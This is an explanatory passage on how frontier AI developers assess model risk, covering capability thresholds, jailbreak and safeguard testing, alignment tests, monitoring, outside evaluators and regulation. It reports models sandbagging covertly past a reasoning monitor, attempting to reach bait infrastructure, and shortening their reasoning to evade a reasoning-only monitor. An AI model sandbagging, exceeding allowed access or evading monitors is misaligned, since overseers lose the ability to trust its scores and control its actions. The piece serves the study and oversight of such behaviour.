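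The argument also assumes that Astra did not deliberately underperform on the tests. When OpenAI told the model to sandbag covertly on questions about dangerous knowledge, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberately wrong answers. The finding that Astra was below Critical therefore relies partly on evidence that the model has no propensity to deceive its testers.

OpenAI used another set of tests to place Astra below High for AI self-improvement, the ability to help build better AI systems. In one test, the model had to find the causes of 41 real faults in the company's research experiments, faults that had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. It solved 78%, which was below the indicative threshold. The evidence came mostly from tasks with clear answers and limited budgets. The model could speed up the training of a small language model, for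 example, but OpenAI noted that this does not show it could design and run training at the largest scale.

Anthropic's findings on Claude Opus 5.5 were also split, with the model reaching the company's first threshold for chemical and biological weapons but not the second. Evidence of what the model can do is enough to support the first finding, but the second requires an argument that the model lacks the relevant capabilities. High scores on the same tests could therefore strengthen the first finding and weaken the second.

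### GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026), in passages that thezvi quotes, describes GPT-6.2 Astra, then OpenAI's best public model, as the company's first externally deployed model to meet the High threshold for self-improvement. GPT-6.2 Sol, a lighter model released with it, did not meet that threshold. Both were Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry.

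The tests for self-improvement covered the same skills as before. The first stage tested whether the model could find faults in research and write faster programs for OpenAI's chips. The second tested whether it could train a small language model faster, improve a finished one through further training, and do well in machine-learning competitions. thezvi thinks these tests don't give a full picture on their own but are good enough when combined with OpenAI's experience of using the model. He also notes that Astra and Sol scored very close together on an overall index of capabilities, although they differed substantially on several individual tests.

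Outsiders can run some of these tests, but they can't see how useful the model has been to OpenAI's researchers. A study that compared teams with and without the model on similar research projects would measure this more directly. It would be the equivalent of an uplift trial and slow for the same reasons.

A self-improvement threshold is also unusual because the developer is the most important user. A model can speed up AI research inside the company long before anyone else has access, so a rule that applies only to external release would come too late. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), OpenAI evaluated the model's behaviour and improved the isolation of its research systems before expanding internal use. It also built a central system, Control Room, which monitors the models' tasks and can stop them.

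In cybersecurity, Infobae reports that GPT-6.2 Astra gained full control in 53.5% of attempts on flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. In September, OpenAI had reported 39% for GPT-6 Astra on flaws from the same period, so the test or set-up had probably changed. Irregular again found that no model could attack a fully protected target, and all 15 of its hardest challenges remained unsolved.

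In early tests, both GPT-6.2 models were worse than their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, at resisting jailbreaks. OpenAI tightened the default limits on risky cyber requests and acknowledged that this made the models less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for some permitted security work. The evidence about safeguards had changed, although the capability finding was Critical for both generations.

### When the question becomes whether the safeguards hold

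Once a model has crossed a threshold, further capability tests can't show that it is safe to release. The developer has to show that its safeguards stop people from misusing the model, and that the model won't do serious harm on its own initiative. OpenAI treats these as two separate risks for Astra and requires protection against each during development and after release.

To assess the risk of misuse, evaluators attack the safeguards. On one set of jailbreak tests about cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards have to stop most of the requests that the model doesn't refuse. If a filter caught 95% of those requests for Astra, about 0.4% of attempts would succeed, but an attacker who could make 100 independent attempts would still have about a one-in-three chance of succeeding at least once.

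This is why developers also ban users and look for suspicious patterns over many conversations. In biology, OpenAI assumes that an attacker would need repeated help with several steps, so one answer that slips through is less worrying, but in a cyberattack a single working exploit could be enough. The layers may also fail together, because a prompt that confuses the model may confuse the filter too.

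To assess the risk that a model will cause harm on its own initiative, evaluators test its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gave models very hard or impossible hacking tasks and left nearby infrastructure open to attack as bait. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the bait in 56% of tests when its production safeguards were off, while Astra never tried to reach it.

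That is a large improvement, but the evidence covers only one kind of temptation in one kind of test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that developers can't test a model in every possible situation, so they have to rely on proxies, as they do for capabilities. It describes three sources of evidence: fixed tests, observations of the model in training and use, and AI agents that try to provoke bad behaviour.

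Evaluation awareness makes these tests harder to interpret. In one study, models that often reasoned about how they were being assessed respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. OpenAI found this surprising because a model that recognises a test might be expected to behave better in it. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use, so the tests were useful for comparing models even if their estimates of the rate of bad behaviour were wrong.

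Monitoring gives some protection if the alignment tests were misleading. For Astra, OpenAI added classifiers that check the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task. But a monitor that reads only the reasoning is easier to evade. When Astra was told to attack the bait and warned that a monitor would read only its reasoning, it wrote less reasoning, and the monitor caught fewer of the successful attacks. A monitor that could also read the model's actions caught all of the successful attacks. This suggests that developers should give monitors access to actions wherever they can.

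### Reviews before and after release

A developer that waits until a model is finished may do the most important review too late. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides the work into three stages, with safety reviews as the model advances.

| Stage | Main concern | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Research | The model escapes or attacks something during training or testing | Isolated environments |
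| Internal deployment | The model misbehaves while doing real work for the company | Alignment tests and close monitoring |
| External deployment | Many users misuse the model, or it misbehaves on a large scale | Safeguards against both, including monitoring |

OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra through an early version of this process. The model had to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it, and OpenAI then restricted its use for a period before making it more widely available inside the company as a coding agent. That experience shaped the monitoring OpenAI used for the public release.

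OpenAI has proposed an even earlier check. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published in September, argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement-learning run on a frontier model. Ideally this would be a full safety case, like those in aviation or nuclear power, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration because new and unpredictable behaviour can emerge at each level of capability.

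Abilities develop during training, so with staged reviews, if a checkpoint crosses a threshold, the developer can add protection before continuing. But staged reviews also require more decisions, and the earlier ones have to rely on quick tests and cautious assumptions.

### What outside testers can do with the access and time they get

Outside evaluators can check a developer's findings, but their access limits what they can conclude. The table subdivides the black-box, grey-box and white-box levels of access.

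| Access | What the tester can do | What the result can support |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the release version | Give it questions and tasks with all safeguards on | A finding about what an ordinary user can get |
| Queries to a helpful-only version without filters | Measure ability, using the tester's own tools and long runs | A finding that the model can do a task, while failures give only a lower bound |
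| Full reasoning and some activations | Look for a plan to fail, or use probes to detect awareness of the test | Reasons to trust or doubt a low score |
| Weights, or a controlled interface for training | Train the model on the task, or change its activations and test again | The strongest case available that the model can't do the task |

Having access to a model on paper can also be less useful to evaluators than it sounds. AISI relied on summaries of GPT-6 Astra's reasoning to test how well people could monitor the model, but up to 80% of these summaries were missing from long simulated cyberattacks. OpenAI reports that AISI could not complete its tests of the model as an agent and that limited time reduced the depth of its analysis. AISI found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring but made no claim about whether the model would succeed.

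Outside testers also have to work quickly. SecureBio started testing GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, 22 days before OpenAI published the system card, and had only 11 days left after OpenAI supplied the corrected versions on 6 November. This was enough time to find and fix a serious weakness in the safeguards, which is a good argument for giving outsiders access before release. It was too short for a trial with human participants, and would have been tight for a thorough fine-tuning study even with full access to the weights.

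A longer arrangement began in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors who would work with the company's internal systems. Depending on the task, they can receive saved versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that Apollo is to have six people inside the company for four months.

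With that much time and access, assessors can study how training shaped a model's behaviour, which is hardly possible in a three-week test before release. However, the first assessments concern alignment and safeguards, and do not include a general check of whether OpenAI has assigned its models the right capability level.

### What the law requires

The law has begun to require some of this work, but it leaves most of the decisions to developers. The European Union's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers of these models must evaluate them using standardised, state-of-the-art protocols and tools, and must carry out and document adversarial testing. The EU's AI Office can also conduct its own evaluations of a model.

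Companies can show that they comply by following a more detailed, voluntary Code of Practice. It calls for independent outside evaluations as well as internal ones, with exceptions, such as when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part, though the Act does not require them to use outside evaluators. They must also summarise for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally.

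New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Neither state sets a score at which a developer must withhold a model.

A company's legal duties may not match its own rules. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May, explains how the company's practices correspond to Californian and European requirements. According to this document, OpenAI's separate Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently from those requirements and does not depend on how much computing was used in training. A model could therefore cross one of OpenAI's own thresholds without falling under a particular legal duty.

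Courts may also become involved after something has gone wrong. California sued OpenAI in November 2026. The state's attorney general said that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", ITPro reports. A court may have to consider whether OpenAI's precautions were adequate.

### Should developers judge their own models?

In all the decisions above, the developer chose the thresholds, designed or selected most of the tests, and decided what the results meant. It also stood to profit from a release. Critics object that a company in that position can set an easy test, drop a test that produces an awkward result, or interpret mixed evidence in its own favour, without anyone outside being able to tell.

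OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra does not fit the harshest version of this criticism. The company designated the model Critical even though Irregular had seen no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and it treated the model as High in biology on incomplete evidence. But both findings allowed release with safeguards, so they don't show what OpenAI would do if a finding ruled out release. In the same card, OpenAI also retired two of its three earlier tests for Critical biology. It gave good reasons, and Astra had scored below the threshold on both retired tests, but the company was free to choose the replacements and their thresholds.

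One reply is that developers already use outside evaluators. Their results can contradict the developer's own, and SecureBio's report led to a change before release. But outside evaluators depend on the developer for access, and the developer can still release the model over their objections.

Embedded assessors are meant to provide something closer to an audit. Researchers quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) say OpenAI's programme falls well short of the "employee-like access" that its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, criticises the programme's narrow scope and the lack of access to the company's internal messages. She also says only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, who can point out problems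 that an outsider wouldn't know to look for.

OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

Publication terms are a better test of independence than the number of people on site. According to thezvi, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It can't publish what it learned from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can say if OpenAI refuses to confirm it. These terms still give OpenAI a lot of control, but they make it harder to suppress a problem without readers noticing.

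Developers can also publish their methods so that others can check them. OpenAI's cards give scores, thresholds and many details of the tests, so readers could see that one of Astra's biology results depended on how refusals were treated. If some tests have to stay secret, a developer could let a qualified outsider rerun them and publish whether the results agree. The outsider would also need to be free to say that the threshold was too high.
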